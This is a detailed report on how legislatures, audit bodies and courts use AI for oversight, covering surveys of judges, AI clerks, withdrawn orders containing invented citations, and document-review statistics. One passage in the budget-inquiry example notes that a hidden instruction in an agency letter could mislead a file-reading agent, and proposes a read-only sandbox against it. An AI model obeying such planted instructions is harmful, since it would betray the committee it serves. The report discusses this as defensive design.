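Staff have already built agent-like tools outside the official systems. Zachary Florman, a House communications director, used his own Gemini subscription to build a bot that watches for new bills, summarises them with page references and flags procedural moves the majority might otherwise slip past members, which helps members check their own leaders. An aide to the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had Claude build a program that tracked the public statements of his own party's members. Jeffries's office told the Washington Sun that the aide had done this in a personal capacity, according to Truthout's *Jeffries Staffer Created AI Program to Monitor Communications of Democratic Caucus Members*. The same techniques could track a cabinet department's promises,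 but the aide was working on his party's messaging.

Careless use could also make oversight worse. In the summer of 2026 an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's reply into the public summary of a defence amendment. Nobody had reread the first line, so the summary included a timestamp and the words "Claude responded". A false figure would be harder to spot than a timestamp, and if a committee used one in a hearing, a witness who caught it could spend the rest of the hearing talking about the committee's mistake.

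### Research services and audit offices

Legislatures hand much of their detailed work to specialist bodies. In Congress, the Congressional Research Service (CRS) answers members' questions, the Congressional Budget Office estimates what laws will cost and the GAO audits programmes.

The CRS has been cautious about AI. In March 2026, the acting Librarian of Congress told a House subcommittee that the CRS could not accept a single invented fact or bad citation, while asking for $5.4 million for a platform for training models on confidential congressional data. Wilson replied that no AI system can be perfectly accurate, so under that standard an expensive platform would go unused. She added that the CRS had tested AI on bill summaries for years and still had thousands of bills without summaries.

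How the Congressional Research Service (CRS) can use AI depends on where the output goes. The CRS cannot let a model send an unchecked legal analysis to a senator. But an analyst can check a draft bill summary against the bill in a few minutes, and a corrected draft is better than no summary. The Committee on House Administration's *The Congressional Research Service and the Future of AI-Enabled Policy Analysis* (2026) announced a hearing on the subject for 25 June, so the House has at least taken up the issue.

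The GAO is further along. Wilson left it out of a proposed $650,000 fund for eight other congressional bodies to test AI tools because it has an Innovation Lab. The GAO also has better measures of its work than the rest of Congress. Each year it publishes the financial benefits of its work and the share of its recommendations from four years earlier that agencies have carried out. If AI improves audits in 2026, the effect might therefore show up in that share around 2030, but it would be hard to separate from the effects of a change of president or more cooperative agencies.

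Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts, which despite its name is an audit body that assists the national congress, has gone further in screening. Its Alice system reads federal tender notices and emails auditors about suspicious ones. Auditors can then question a tender before the government signs a contract, which is much easier than recovering the money afterwards. Brazil's comptroller general, who belongs to the executive, first developed the system.

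Brazilian officials credit Alice's alerts with the suspension or cancellation of tenders worth billions of reais. That total overstates the savings, because a government usually still needs the goods and runs the tender again. It also doesn't show how many of the bad tenders auditors would have found anyway, or how much time they spent on false alarms. A better test would have auditors review random samples of the tenders Alice flagged and the tenders it passed, without knowing which were which.

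The court also introduced ChatTCU in 2023, an assistant that uses OpenAI's models and, unlike a Senate chatbot, can look up the court's own precedents and case files. This suggests that a public audit body can connect a language model to its files without giving it access to everything. But the number of people who use an assistant doesn't show whether it improves audits.

### Other parliaments

The UK's most relevant system, Parlex, belongs to the government. Ministers announced it in January 2025 to help officials shape their plans and get bills through both houses. It searches decades of parliamentary debate, so an official can learn which MPs are likely to object and what they have said before. MPs could use the same technique to search ministers' past promises, but the best-known AI experiment by an MP so far, Mark Sewards's 2025 chatbot modelled on himself, was for talking to constituents.

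The European Parliament uses Claude to let people search its archives of more than two million documents. Anthropic, which supplies Claude, claims that this cut the time needed to find and analyse documents by 80%, but that figure covers archive research and is little evidence of how well members scrutinise the European Commission. In February 2026, according to press reports, the Parliament switched off the built-in AI features on members' work devices because its IT staff could not guarantee the security of data sent to outside servers. Like the US Senate, it accepts AI on selected documents and worries most about tools that can access members' own correspondence.

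Harris draws further examples from a University of Bologna paper. Chile's CAMINAR platform analyses amendments, assesses the effects of regulations and tracks bills. The Ulysses system in Brazil's Chamber of Deputies analyses public comments on bills, and Italy transcribes debates automatically. Chile's platform comes closest to checking the executive, because assessing a regulation's effects can reveal that a ministry misjudged them. Most of the others help parliaments make laws and keep records.

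The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of national parliaments, published *Guidelines for AI in Parliaments* in December 2024. The guidelines advise parliaments to begin with small, low-risk projects, train staff and keep people responsible for decisions. This is good advice for avoiding embarrassing mistakes, but it steers parliaments towards transcription and summaries and away from sensitive investigations where AI might add most to oversight.

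Poorer legislatures may have the most to gain from AI. South Dakota's state lawmakers have no full-time staff, and Senator Amber Hulse told The Washington Post that she uses AI for policy research, speeches and drafting laws. Without it, she would do this work alone or depend on officials and lobbyists for information, but she has nobody to check the AI's answers.

### One oversight task, with a chatbot and with an agent

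Suppose an official tells a congressional subcommittee that his agency spent $40 million last year on a new computer system for benefit claims. The subcommittee has the hearing transcript, the agency's budget request, a year of monthly spending reports and three years of letters from the agency. The agency signed contracts worth $40 million from its technology account but has paid only $22 million of that so far, and it charged $15 million of work by the same contractor to an account for office support.

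With a chatbot, the aide uploads the transcript and asks for every factual claim in it. The chatbot lists 30. To check the spending claim, she uploads the technology account's reports, and the chatbot marks the claim as wrong because the agency had paid only $22 million. This is a false alarm, because the official's $40 million was the agency's obligations (the sums it had committed to pay), while the $22 million was its outlays (the sums it had actually paid). An experienced budget aide would notice the confusion, correct the question and find that $40 million matches. She would then move on to the next claim without learning of the other $15 million, because she would have no reason to upload the office support reports.

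An agent with access to the subcommittee's folder could open all the reports and search every account for the contractor's name. It would find the $15 million, run a short program to add up the figures and produce a table with each claim, the matching number and the page number. It might also find a letter from two years earlier in which the agency promised to keep the total cost under $45 million. The aide would still need to ask the agency whether the extra $15 million paid for the claims system or for something unrelated.

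Suppose the aide needs ten minutes per claim to find and upload the right documents and three minutes to check the answer. Thirty claims then take her six and a half hours with a chatbot. With an agent, she might spend half an hour setting up the task and the same three minutes checking each claim, or two hours in total. The agent saves time, but its larger benefit in this example is that it searches places where she had no reason to look.

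Some agent failures are harder to notice. If the contractor billed the office support account through a subsidiary with a different name, the agent might miss the $15 million and report that the official's figure was correct. Ho and Martin's agent, which read only the top ten results of each search, made a similar omission. The aide should therefore ask for a list of the files the agent opened and the searches it ran, and try a few searches herself.

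The agent in this example doesn't need access to anyone's inbox. The subcommittee could copy the files for one inquiry into a separate workspace, let the agent read them but not change them, and block it from sending anything out. A hidden instruction in one of the agency's letters could still mislead the agent, but it couldn't send the files to anyone. This would keep most of the benefit and avoid the worst of the risks that worry the Senate, though someone would have to build and maintain the workspace. The case for allowing agents is stronger when all the documents are public, as budget requests and hearing transcripts usually are. Yet when NPR reported on the Senate's rules, the Senate had approved no agent tools, even for public documents.

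The contractor's invoices would probably show what the $15 million bought. The agency has them, so the subcommittee would have to request or subpoena them before any AI system could read them.

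## What AI do courts have, and could it strengthen judicial review?

If an agency refuses to hand over its contractor's invoices, a subcommittee may have to ask a court to enforce its subpoena. Judges and their clerks read the parties' filings, research the law and write a decision with reasons. Judicial review is this process of testing a government action against the law. Companies already sell AI for this reading, research and writing, and many judges have tried it.

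### How many federal judges use AI

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of US federal judges from December 2025. Of 502 judges picked at random from the 1,738 serving in the bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals courts, 112 replied. Co-author Xavier Rodriguez is a federal judge in Texas who uses AI in his work.

Of the 112 judges, 61.6% had used at least one of the survey's twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. When later asked what they used AI for, 51% said they did not use it in their work. Fifteen of those judges had earlier reported using one of the tools, so the 61.6% includes some who hardly think of themselves as users.

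The most popular tool was Westlaw's AI research feature, which 38.4% had tried, followed by ChatGPT at 28.6%. Only one judge had used Claude. Legal research was the most common task (30%), ahead of reviewing documents (15.5%). Two judges reported using AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders, and two reported using it to make decisions.

Among the judges, 45.5% said court administrators had offered no AI training, and another 15.7% were not sure. About three quarters of those who remembered an offer had attended. District judges, who are often the first to hear a challenge to a federal policy, had the lowest rates of training and use. Only 16.7% had attended training, and 46.5% had never used any of the tools.

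A third of the judges let their staff use AI, 17.6% discouraged it without forbidding it, 20.4% formally prohibited it and 24.1% had no official policy. These labels don't precisely describe what judges allow. One judge who "encourages" AI forbids it for writing orders, and another who "prohibits" it allows AI research in Westlaw.

The survey's margin of error is about nine percentage points, but that covers only random sampling error. A bigger worry is that more than three quarters of the judges did not answer. If judges who use AI were twice as likely to reply as those who don't, about 45% of judges would actually be users. If they were half as likely, perhaps because they didn't want to admit using it, the figure would be about 76%. Nobody knows which is closer. Only six appeals judges replied, which is too few to draw conclusions about appeals judges in general.

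### AI clerks

Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, and LexisNexis have contracts to supply AI tools to the federal courts. State courts are also trying Learned Hand, a start-up's "AI clerk" that combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to write research memos and draft orders. Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* reports that, according to the start-up, trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court use it.

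The Los Angeles County court has a contract of about $314,000 with the company Learned Hand, and Riverside has one for $10,000, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026). In Los Angeles, six judges and their research attorneys use the company's AI tool in civil cases to summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings. A court spokesperson said the tool was being tested on motions that judges had already decided, but the contract also allows tests on live cases. The company says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had published no results when CalMatters reported in May.

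The Los Angeles contract would also allow the tool in criminal cases, including for motions to suppress evidence and petitions from people already convicted. Those are two of the main ways a local court checks the police and prosecutors. Officials would not describe in detail how they would decide whether the tool was good enough for this work.

### Orders that judges had to withdraw

In 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, had to replace orders that contained errors made by AI. Wingate's case was a challenge to the Mississippi education board's teaching policies, and Neals's was a securities lawsuit. Between them, the orders cited cases that didn't exist, misdescribed allegations and included invented quotations. One described motions to dismiss as denied when courts had granted them.

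Wingate blamed a clerk, and Neals blamed an intern. Neals then banned AI from research and drafting in his chambers, according to a letter he sent to Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) describes the letter. The federal courts had issued interim guidance on AI in July 2025 but declined to publish it.

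In both cases the parties' lawyers found the errors, not the judge, because they knew the case and could look up the citations. Their checking worked well enough for a published order, but lawyers never see the memos and summaries that a judge reads beforehand. One judge in the survey had heard of a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified.

### Would faster courts check power better?

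To measure the time AI could save, Rodriguez recorded how long he took to write a 130-page ruling in the usual way, then had an AI tool draft the findings of fact from the public filings. He estimates that the parties could have had their ruling in two months instead of ten. This is one judge's estimate for one case, and he had already written the ruling himself, which makes checking a draft much easier.

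Eight months would matter a good deal in a lawsuit against the government, because a policy usually stays in force while the case goes on. But in the most urgent cases judges can already block a policy within days. Wingate's flawed order was one of these fast rulings, a temporary restraining order, so its problem was not a lack of speed. The government can also appeal, and a faster trial judge would not speed up the higher courts.

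AI may also give courts more work. Several judges in the survey complained that people without lawyers now use it to produce long filings that look sophisticated and are often frivolous. The government also brings cases as well as defending them, so a court that works through criminal cases twice as fast helps prosecutors at least as much as defendants, unless it also examines police conduct more closely.

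There is a better argument for AI that helps judges see what else a ruling would affect. In 2010 Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in a case about the president's power to dismiss officials, attached a 43-page appendix of other officials whose jobs the ruling might affect. Ho and Martin used STARA, a statute-searching tool from Ho's laboratory at Stanford, to repeat the search. In under an hour it found 93% of the protected officials on Breyer's list and at least eight more who plausibly belonged there. One of the eight was the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, whose protection from dismissal the Supreme Court struck down about a decade after Breyer's dissent. Most judges could not spare their clerks for such a search, which shows how far a ruling would shift power between Congress and the president.

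AI did less well at suggesting questions for a hearing. Ho and Martin found that a model asked about each issue in proportion to the space it took up in the briefs, while judges often ask about whatever the parties have avoided. If a government lawyer says as little as possible about the weakest part of his case, a tool that follows the briefs will help him by suggesting few questions about it.

### A place for judges to test AI

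Ho and Martin think judges who want to use AI now have poor options. Some chambers ban it, but clerks can still use chatbots on their phones, and personal accounts give confidential work weak protection. Legal databases are familiar, but when the researchers asked Westlaw's AI survey tool to list federal crimes, it found fewer than half as many as Google's Gemini Deep Research and listed 121 provisions that don't exist. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters declined to take part in other efforts to compare such products, so courts have little independent evidence of how well they work.

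A court system could also build its own model. South Korea's Supreme Court is developing one for sentencing, for more than $7 million. Ho and Martin doubt that US courts have the technical staff to do this, and doing so would mean relying on smaller open models.

They propose instead a test environment on a secure website, where judges and staff could put the same question to several frontier models. The judiciary would control who logs in, set the rules and keep the records. The models would stay on their makers' computers, under one contract for all the courts. Judges would begin with public documents only. They could inspect each model's sources and steps, and compare its answer with ordinary research or with the known outcome of a case. The system would record which version of a model gave each answer, since an update might change the answer. Each court would also hold regular sessions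 where judges and clerks describe what went wrong.

Such a site need not cost much. Stanford runs a similar one for nearly 40,000 students and staff with one or two full-time engineers, a part-time employee and some contractors, and pays tens of thousands of dollars a month for the models.

The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a nonprofit that supports state courts, already offers judges and court staff a site for testing AI, which it describes in *AI sandbox*.

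| | Ho and Martin's proposal | NCSC's sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The judiciary | A nonprofit |
| Models | Several frontier models, side by side | A tool based on ChatGPT, with some choice of models |
| Protection of data | Contracts that forbid training on it or keeping it | Data stays in NCSC's Microsoft cloud unless the user leaves for a commercial product |
| Main activity | Comparing answers with ordinary research and known outcomes | Getting used to AI, with a library of example prompts |

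Judges can use NCSC's site to learn what a chatbot is like, but a court system could not use it to decide which model to trust with which task. To decide that, the judiciary would need an agreed set of test cases. It could run a model on 100 past challenges to agency rules, then count how many of the legal flaws that decided those cases the model found and how many flaws it made up. The cases would have to be recent or unpublished, because a model may have been trained on the famous ones.

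### England and Brazil

The judiciary of England and Wales gives judges Microsoft's Copilot Chat on their work computers. Its published guidance treats summarising as a suitable use of AI but advises against legal research, because AI is a poor way to find information that a judge cannot check independently. Legal research was the most common use among the American judges in the survey, but they mostly do it in products linked to real cases, which makes it easier to catch anything the AI has invented. The English guidance also says that judges generally need not disclose the preparatory work behind a judgment. In 2025 a tax tribunal judge, Christopher McNall, nevertheless disclosed that he had used AI to summarise documents, had checked the summaries and had made the decision himself.

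Brazil's courts have tens of millions of pending cases and have gone further in using AI for drafting. Its Supreme Court introduced an assistant called MARIA in December 2024 to produce first drafts of case summaries and reports. In 2025, the National Council of Justice, which supervises most of the country's courts, issued rules requiring human supervision of generative AI.

### Objections to judges using AI

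Using commercial AI could compromise judges' independence. AI companies appear in court themselves, and a company that kept a judge's prompts could learn how she was thinking about its case. Ho and Martin also recall that Uber once identified police regulators and showed them a fake version of its app with nonexistent cars. They want contracts to limit a supplier's ability to treat judges differently from other customers, though courts would still depend on suppliers in other ways.

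AI could also influence courts less visibly, by shaping how judges interpret laws. Since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies on unclear laws, a judge's reading of one word can decide how much power an agency has. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, has argued that language models might help judges work out what words ordinarily mean. But researchers have found that the models' answers change with small changes in the prompt. The answers also reflect training choices that companies don't disclose.

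Judges don't always control the tools either. Samantha Jessner, who chairs the Los Angeles court's technology committee, told CalMatters that she had only recently learned that Learned Hand might be used beyond civil cases.

The parties also have a right to answer whatever might persuade the judge. In Los Angeles and Riverside, courts need to disclose AI use only when AI has written a document entirely, so a litigant may never learn that a judge began with an AI memo. Judges don't show the parties their clerks' memos either, which is a fair defense of this practice for legal research, since anyone can look up a law. It is a much weaker defense for facts. Some judges in the survey used AI for factual research, and if a judge gets information from a model about a medicine or a surveillance device that neither side has put in evidence, nobody has had a chance to dispute it. A sensible rule would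 require judges to disclose any fact or argument that came from AI and that the parties had not raised. This would be a very small burden in ordinary cases.

Errors that judges can't spot are the most serious problem. A clerk can catch an invented case in a minute by searching for it. It is much harder to notice a missing document, like the comments that Ho and Martin's agent never retrieved, or a false assumption in the judge's own question. When Ho and Martin tested a model on a case about TikTok, one question misstated what an earlier ruling had held, and the model accepted the mistake and reasoned from it. A judge who has misunderstood a precedent could therefore become more confident in that misunderstanding.

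Workload makes this worse. One judge in the survey, who has 3,500 to 5,500 cases at a time, said he was unlikely to catch invented cases in lawyers' briefs unless the other side pointed them out. A Los Angeles judge told CalMatters that colleagues might "get stuck" on the tool's first analysis, and research on over-reliance on AI gives some support to that concern. Judges could reduce this risk by writing down a provisional view before they open the AI's draft, though they would save less time.

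### When the agency's own AI is on trial

Judges also have to review decisions that agencies make with AI, and Caputo proposes three new legal doctrines for doing so.

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 disability claims a year, 10,000 of them from people with long COVID. An AI system recommends whether to approve each claim, and an official signs the decision. The system recommends approving 40% of claims. The supplier then installs a new version, which recommends approving 39%. Nobody at the agency decided to be stricter with people who have long COVID, but their recommended approval rate has dropped from 40% to 25%. For everyone else, it has risen slightly, to about 40.6%.

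Caputo would add a **Model and System Dossier** to the record that courts already check, covering any AI system the agency relied on. It would describe what the system does, how often officials overrule it, what data it was trained on, how well it performs for different groups, every change made to it and who is responsible for it. In the example, a claimant's lawyer could see from the file when the new version arrived. She could also see the drop for claimants with long COVID, if the agency had tested that group separately.

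**The material-model-change trigger.** Agencies must follow a public procedure to amend a rule, but they can update software quietly. Caputo argues that an update which substantially changes results amounts to amending the rule. He would consider changes in overall outcomes, the system's reasoning, its basic design and its effects on particular groups. If the agency had said in advance that it would act only when the overall approval rate moved by two points, the new version would not trigger action, but its effect on long COVID patients should still count as material. The agency would then have to update the Dossier, announce the change and explain its expected effects.

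Caputo isn't entirely clear about how much procedure this involves. He describes it as lighter than the full process of inviting and answering public comments, but also says the existing process for amending rules should apply when an update changes the standard in practice. The difference matters a lot for an agency that updates its model four times a year.

**Deference to audit.** Because a judge can't tell whether the model weighs medical evidence properly, under this doctrine she would ask whether the agency had documented, tested and monitored the system, and whether independent auditors had confirmed this. If so, she would presume the technical side of the decision was reasonable, and the claimant would have to point to a specific flaw, such as the 15-point drop. If the agency had skipped the audit, she would be much more sceptical.

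If the claimant won, cancelling every decision would reopen 100,000 claims. Caputo thinks courts should often send the problem back to the agency without cancelling all the decisions. Here the agency could re-examine the 7,500 long COVID claims it had refused. The old version would have approved about 1,500 of them, but the agency would have to check the claims to find out which.

The doctrines would let judges review AI without understanding how it works or having any AI of their own. The difficulty is choosing the auditors. Caputo suggests a combination of the agency's own staff, the GAO, inspectors general and a central office, possibly in the White House budget office. Only the GAO works for Congress. The others are part of the executive branch, so a president could end up appointing the people whose approval makes his agencies harder to sue. Courts could avoid this by deferring only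 to audits from outside the executive branch, but the GAO would then need many more technical staff.

The cost is also uncertain. Caputo accepts that his proposal fails if audit costs rise as fast as the systems' complexity, because the Dossier would then just add paperwork. No court has adopted these doctrines, so there is no evidence yet on whether this would happen. Like any review that depends on complaints, the doctrines would do little about secret surveillance.

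### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Government lawyers also bring AI output into court as evidence, for example when a program matches a face in a video to the defendant's. Federal rules require an expert witness's methods to be reliable, but a party can sometimes present a machine's output without an expert. In August 2025 the judiciary's rulemakers published a draft, Rule 707, that would hold such output to the same standard as expert testimony, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. Public comment closed in February 2026, and the effort has since stalled.

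For now, judges must apply the older rules to AI evidence case by case. Defendants whose lawyers can afford an expert to challenge the software will do better than those whose lawyers can't. The draft would not have covered deepfakes, for which the rulemakers kept a separate proposal in reserve. One judge in the survey expected people, years from now, to cite the attempts to write a deepfake rule as an example of the courts "stumbling around in the dark".

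## How well can AI search the records of a powerful organisation?

Judges and committees can examine only the records that somebody has obtained and searched. In a lawsuit, each side can demand documents that bear on the dispute, a process US lawyers call discovery. The side that holds the documents searches for them and decides which are "responsive", meaning that they answer the request. Congressional committees, prosecutors and many regulators can demand documents or testimony without suing anybody, by issuing a legal order called a subpoena. The recipient usually does the searching here too. In an inspection or a raid, officials copy the files or take the computers and search them themselves, as reporters do with a leak.

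An overseer's AI is most useful when the overseer receives the whole collection of records. If an agency's own lawyers choose which documents to hand over, the AI can search only those.

### The steps of a review

Lawyers call the use of software for this work technology-assisted review. It usually goes like this:

1. Lawyers decide whose files to collect and for which dates, then copy the emails, attachments and messages.
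2. Software removes duplicates. Many teams also run keyword searches at this point and drop every document that doesn't match.
3. The team sets up a classifier, the program that judges whether a document is relevant. With older machine learning, people label documents and the program learns from the labels. With a language model, a lawyer writes instructions like those for a junior reviewer and tests them on documents that people have already read.
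4. The classifier ranks the documents or sorts them into categories.
5. People read the documents it flags.
6. Somebody reads a random sample of the discarded pile. Lawyers call the relevant share of that pile the elusion rate.

In continuous active learning, an older machine-learning method, people read the documents a program ranks highest and mark which are relevant. The program learns from their decisions and ranks the remaining documents again, and they continue until they have found nearly everything relevant. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes a version that starts from a short query or a single relevant document.

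A language model can start reviewing documents without labelled examples. aiR, a tool from the software company Relativity, runs on OpenAI's models. For each document it gives a recommendation, a reason and citations to the text, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*.

### A search through a million documents

Recall is the share of the relevant documents that a search finds. Precision is the share of the flagged documents that are relevant. A search that flags every document has perfect recall but does not reduce the amount of reading.

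Suppose an agency gives a committee 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 are relevant, and the committee's system has 80% recall and 50% precision. The system flags 16,000 documents, of which 8,000 are relevant. It misses the other 2,000 relevant documents, which make up about 0.2% of the 984,000 it discards. At 50 documents an hour, staff need 320 hours to read the flagged documents, compared with 20,000 hours to read everything.

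An elusion rate of 0.2% is less impressive than it sounds, because only 1% of the documents were relevant. A system that flagged nothing would have had an elusion rate of 1%.

The committee also doesn't know that its recall is 80% and has to estimate it. If staff read a random 1,500 documents from the discarded pile, which takes 30 hours, they should expect to find about three relevant ones. At the usual 95% confidence level, finding three is consistent with about 400 to 5,750 missed documents, so recall could be anywhere from 58% to 95%. A sample of 15,000 would narrow that range to 74–86%, but reading it would take 300 hours, nearly as long as reading everything the system flagged.

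If five of the relevant documents are decisive and the system has an independent 80% chance of finding each one, it finds all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). It would need a recall of about 98% to have a 90% chance of finding all five. Even at 80% recall, it is almost certain to find at least one, so a committee that needs a single email to prove that an official knew about a problem is much better placed than one trying to reconstruct a whole decision.

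In practice, the chances of finding each document are unlikely to be independent. If two officials always used the same nickname for a payment, a system might find all their emails about it or none of them. If the chances were independent, the system would almost never miss all five documents, but if it found or missed them as a group, it would miss all five 20% of the time.

### What courts accepted before language models

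*From Process to Evidence* (2026) reports that document review is the only legal use of AI with a solid body of evidence. The task is to sort a fixed set of documents, people can check a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is a rate.

Much of that evidence began with *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011), which analysed a 2009 exercise in which teams searched 569,034 emails for several topics. Two teams that used software did better than the exercise's own assessors would have done by reading every email. These teams found about 69% to 87% of the relevant emails, and 67% to 88% of the emails they selected were relevant, even though only around 1% of the collection was relevant.

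In 2012 Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, became the first judge to approve the approach in a written opinion, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. In 2015 he wrote that courts would permit it whenever the party producing the documents wanted to use it.

People who want documents from somebody else have had less success. Pauline Hyles, who worked for New York City's finance department, sued the city for discrimination and asked the court to make it search with predictive software instead of keywords. In *Hyles v. City of New York*, the judge (Peck, 2016) agreed that such software was generally cheaper and better, but he refused to require it because, under widely used guidelines, the party that holds the documents is best placed to choose how to search them. Its search must be reasonable and proportionate, but it need not use the best tool. He said the city might have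 to search again if Hyles later showed gaps in what it produced. She would have to show those gaps without seeing the city's files.

### Language models against human reviewers

*Beyond the Bar*, an early test with a language model, prompted GPT-4 with the kind of written protocol that lawyers give human reviewers, in a real legal case. Vendors have since run their own tests. Everlaw, which sells the tool it tested, claims in *GenAI Document Review Surpasses Human Performance on Real World Litigation Data* that the tool's results were comparable to those of human reviewers on four sets of documents.

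In 2026 Redgrave, a US law firm that specialises in document disputes, ran a more useful test on 45,004 documents from the public archive of Mallinckrodt, an opioid manufacturer. According to Keeling's *Results Are In*, a document counted only if it contained evidence that the company had complied with, broken or recklessly disregarded federal requirements. An inspector or prosecutor would ask much the same question, which is harder to answer than whether a document mentions opioids.

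One review used aiR. In the other, 24 people worked with Relativity's active learning system. A specialist lawyer then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the results of either review, and Redgrave measured both reviews against his decisions.

| | Language model | Active learning with human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (95% interval) | 88% (78–94%) | 64% (52–75%) |
| Precision (95% interval) | 29% (23–35%) | 39% (30–48%) |
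| Relevant share of the discarded pile | 1% | 3% |
| People's time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

The sample contained just 73 relevant documents. The language model found 64 of them and the human team found 47, but the model also flagged about 160 irrelevant documents, while the team flagged about 73.

The 18 hours don't include reading the documents the model flagged. Over the whole collection, there would be roughly 10,000 of these, which would take about 200 hours to read at 50 an hour. The total would still be only a fifth of the human team's time.

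Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed Redgrave's data and argue that the headline figures come from two different tasks. In the active learning review, a document counted only if a junior reviewer had also marked it as relevant, whereas the language model's choices went through no such check.

When junior reviewers make the final decisions in both reviews, recall is 64% for active learning and 59.5% for the language model. When the software's decisions are final, recall is 97% for active learning and 88% for the language model. However, active learning reached 97% by excluding less than a quarter of the documents, so it would have saved very little reading.

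A newer version of active learning did much better, roughly matching the language model after learning from junior reviewers' decisions on 2,000 documents, about 40 hours of reading. It ran in eight seconds on ordinary computers, after less than an hour of preparing the documents. Cormack and Grossman developed this method, so they have a stake in the result, but Redgrave gave them its data and the software they adapted is public.

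An audit office or a court with little money may not need frontier AI to sort documents by one fixed question, only people who can carefully read and label 2,000 documents. But a language model can start work before anybody has labelled a document, and an investigator whose question changes every week can rewrite its instructions without retraining anything.

#### How reliable is the yardstick?

Reviewers often disagree about which documents are relevant. In the Redgrave test, the junior team rejected 34% of the documents that the specialist accepted, and he rejected 61% of the ones they accepted. Of all the documents that either marked as relevant, they agreed on only 32%. Cormack and Grossman compare this with a merger review in which the Justice Department demanded documents from a company. When two new teams reviewed the company's documents, each agreed with the original reviewers on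 only about 16%. Even an experienced state archivist agreed with his own earlier decisions on only 60% to 81%.

According to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, the specialist also changed some of his own answers. Redgrave showed him the model's reasoning on 151 documents that he had rejected and the model had flagged, and he changed ten of them to relevant. Keeling regards this as a benefit, because the model found evidence that an expert had missed. Cameron objects that nobody can tell whether the model's reasoning was right or merely persuasive, since no second expert checked it and Redgrave never tested whether the model's reasoning could also persuade the specialist to reject documents he had accepted. The objection is fair, though the specialist kept his original decision most of the time.

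Cameron points to a more worrying result. The human team checked its work in the standard way, by sampling the documents it had set aside, and calculated that it had found 100% of the relevant material, when it had actually found 64%. When a reviewer read a relevant document and wrongly rejected it, the check couldn't detect the mistake, and the software learned from it. An overseer who receives a recall figure should therefore ask which documents the producing party sampled.

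Redgrave tested one case, one human team and one set of instructions, and has kept the instructions confidential. Press coverage of the opioid lawsuits may also have helped the language model, an advantage it would not have with an unknown scandal. Relativity declined to tell Cormack and Grossman its usage allowance or what it charged beyond that, so outsiders cannot calculate the cost of using the method on Mallinckrodt's full archive of 1.4 million documents.

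The test also covered only yes-or-no sorting, but investigators want to know who approved a payment, when, and what they had read beforehand. Cameron notes that nobody has comparable evidence for the summaries and chronologies that the same products generate.

### When the other side controls the files

The recall figures above measure only the classifier. In a lawsuit or a response to a subpoena, the organisation has usually chosen whose files to collect and which keywords to apply before the classifier runs. Suppose the chosen employees hold 80% of the relevant documents, the keywords catch 75% of those, and the AI finds 88% of the ones the keywords caught. The overseer would receive about 53% of the relevant documents, but the organisation could truthfully report that its AI had 88% recall.

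LinkedIn subscribers are suing the company, accusing it of monopolising professional networking. In May 2026 LinkedIn disclosed that it would apply 25 search strings to the files of 19 employees, then use an AI tool, aiR, to decide which of the remaining 204,444 documents were responsive to the plaintiffs' requests, with people checking samples. The plaintiffs did not challenge the use of AI, but they asked the court to forbid the keyword step, make LinkedIn run the AI over all of the 19 employees' files, and order it to disclose measures of error, including the elusion rate (the share of documents marked unresponsive that were in fact responsive).

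Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all three requests. She found that processing everything would cost too much, since two employees alone had about 800 gigabytes of data, and that the plaintiffs had not shown any search string to be deficient. She would not order LinkedIn to reveal how well its review worked unless the plaintiffs identified a specific gap in what it had produced. In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck (2026), now a lawyer in private practice, calls this the first federal decision to accept generative AI for making the final decision on whether a document is responsive.

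Beeler's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and a plaintiff with better evidence might get further. But it puts outsiders in a difficult position because, as ComplexDiscovery points out, only the company has the data needed to measure elusion.

A large organisation can also flood the other side with documents. Suppose the agency in the earlier example gives the committee five million documents, with the same 10,000 relevant ones among them. Without AI, reading everything would take 100,000 hours. With AI of the same quality as before, false alarms grow from 8,000 to about 40,000 and reading time from 320 hours to about 970. Flooding triples the work, though a small staff could manage it. It would add more work if the agency included documents that closely resembled the relevant ones.

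A company that uses low-precision AI to choose which documents to produce can unintentionally cause a milder flood of irrelevant ones. At the 29% precision in the Redgrave test, the other side would receive about five irrelevant documents for every two relevant ones.

AI helps much less when records are withheld as privileged. Organisations can withhold confidential communications with their lawyers, and a president can claim executive privilege over advice he received. The organisation first decides for itself what to withhold, though US court rules require it to describe what it withholds, and a judge can read disputed documents in private. An overseer's AI could search a list of 20,000 withheld emails for those that no lawyer sent or received. But some of these may still be privileged, and the AI can't read the emails themselves.

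The investigated organisation can also use AI to search its own complete files for damaging emails before anybody asks for them, and prepare its witnesses accordingly. Cheap review should at least make it harder to argue that a broad search would be too expensive, but that argument has survived so far. Beeler counted the cost of processing, storing and checking the data as well as reading it.

### Investigators who used AI against large companies

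The Conservation Law Foundation, an American environmental group, sued Shell, alleging that the company had failed to prepare a fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut, for rising seas and stronger storms. The foundation needed a court order in 2024 to get the documents. Law360 reports that it then accused Shell of reading its demands in an "artificially restrictive and hypertechnical" way.

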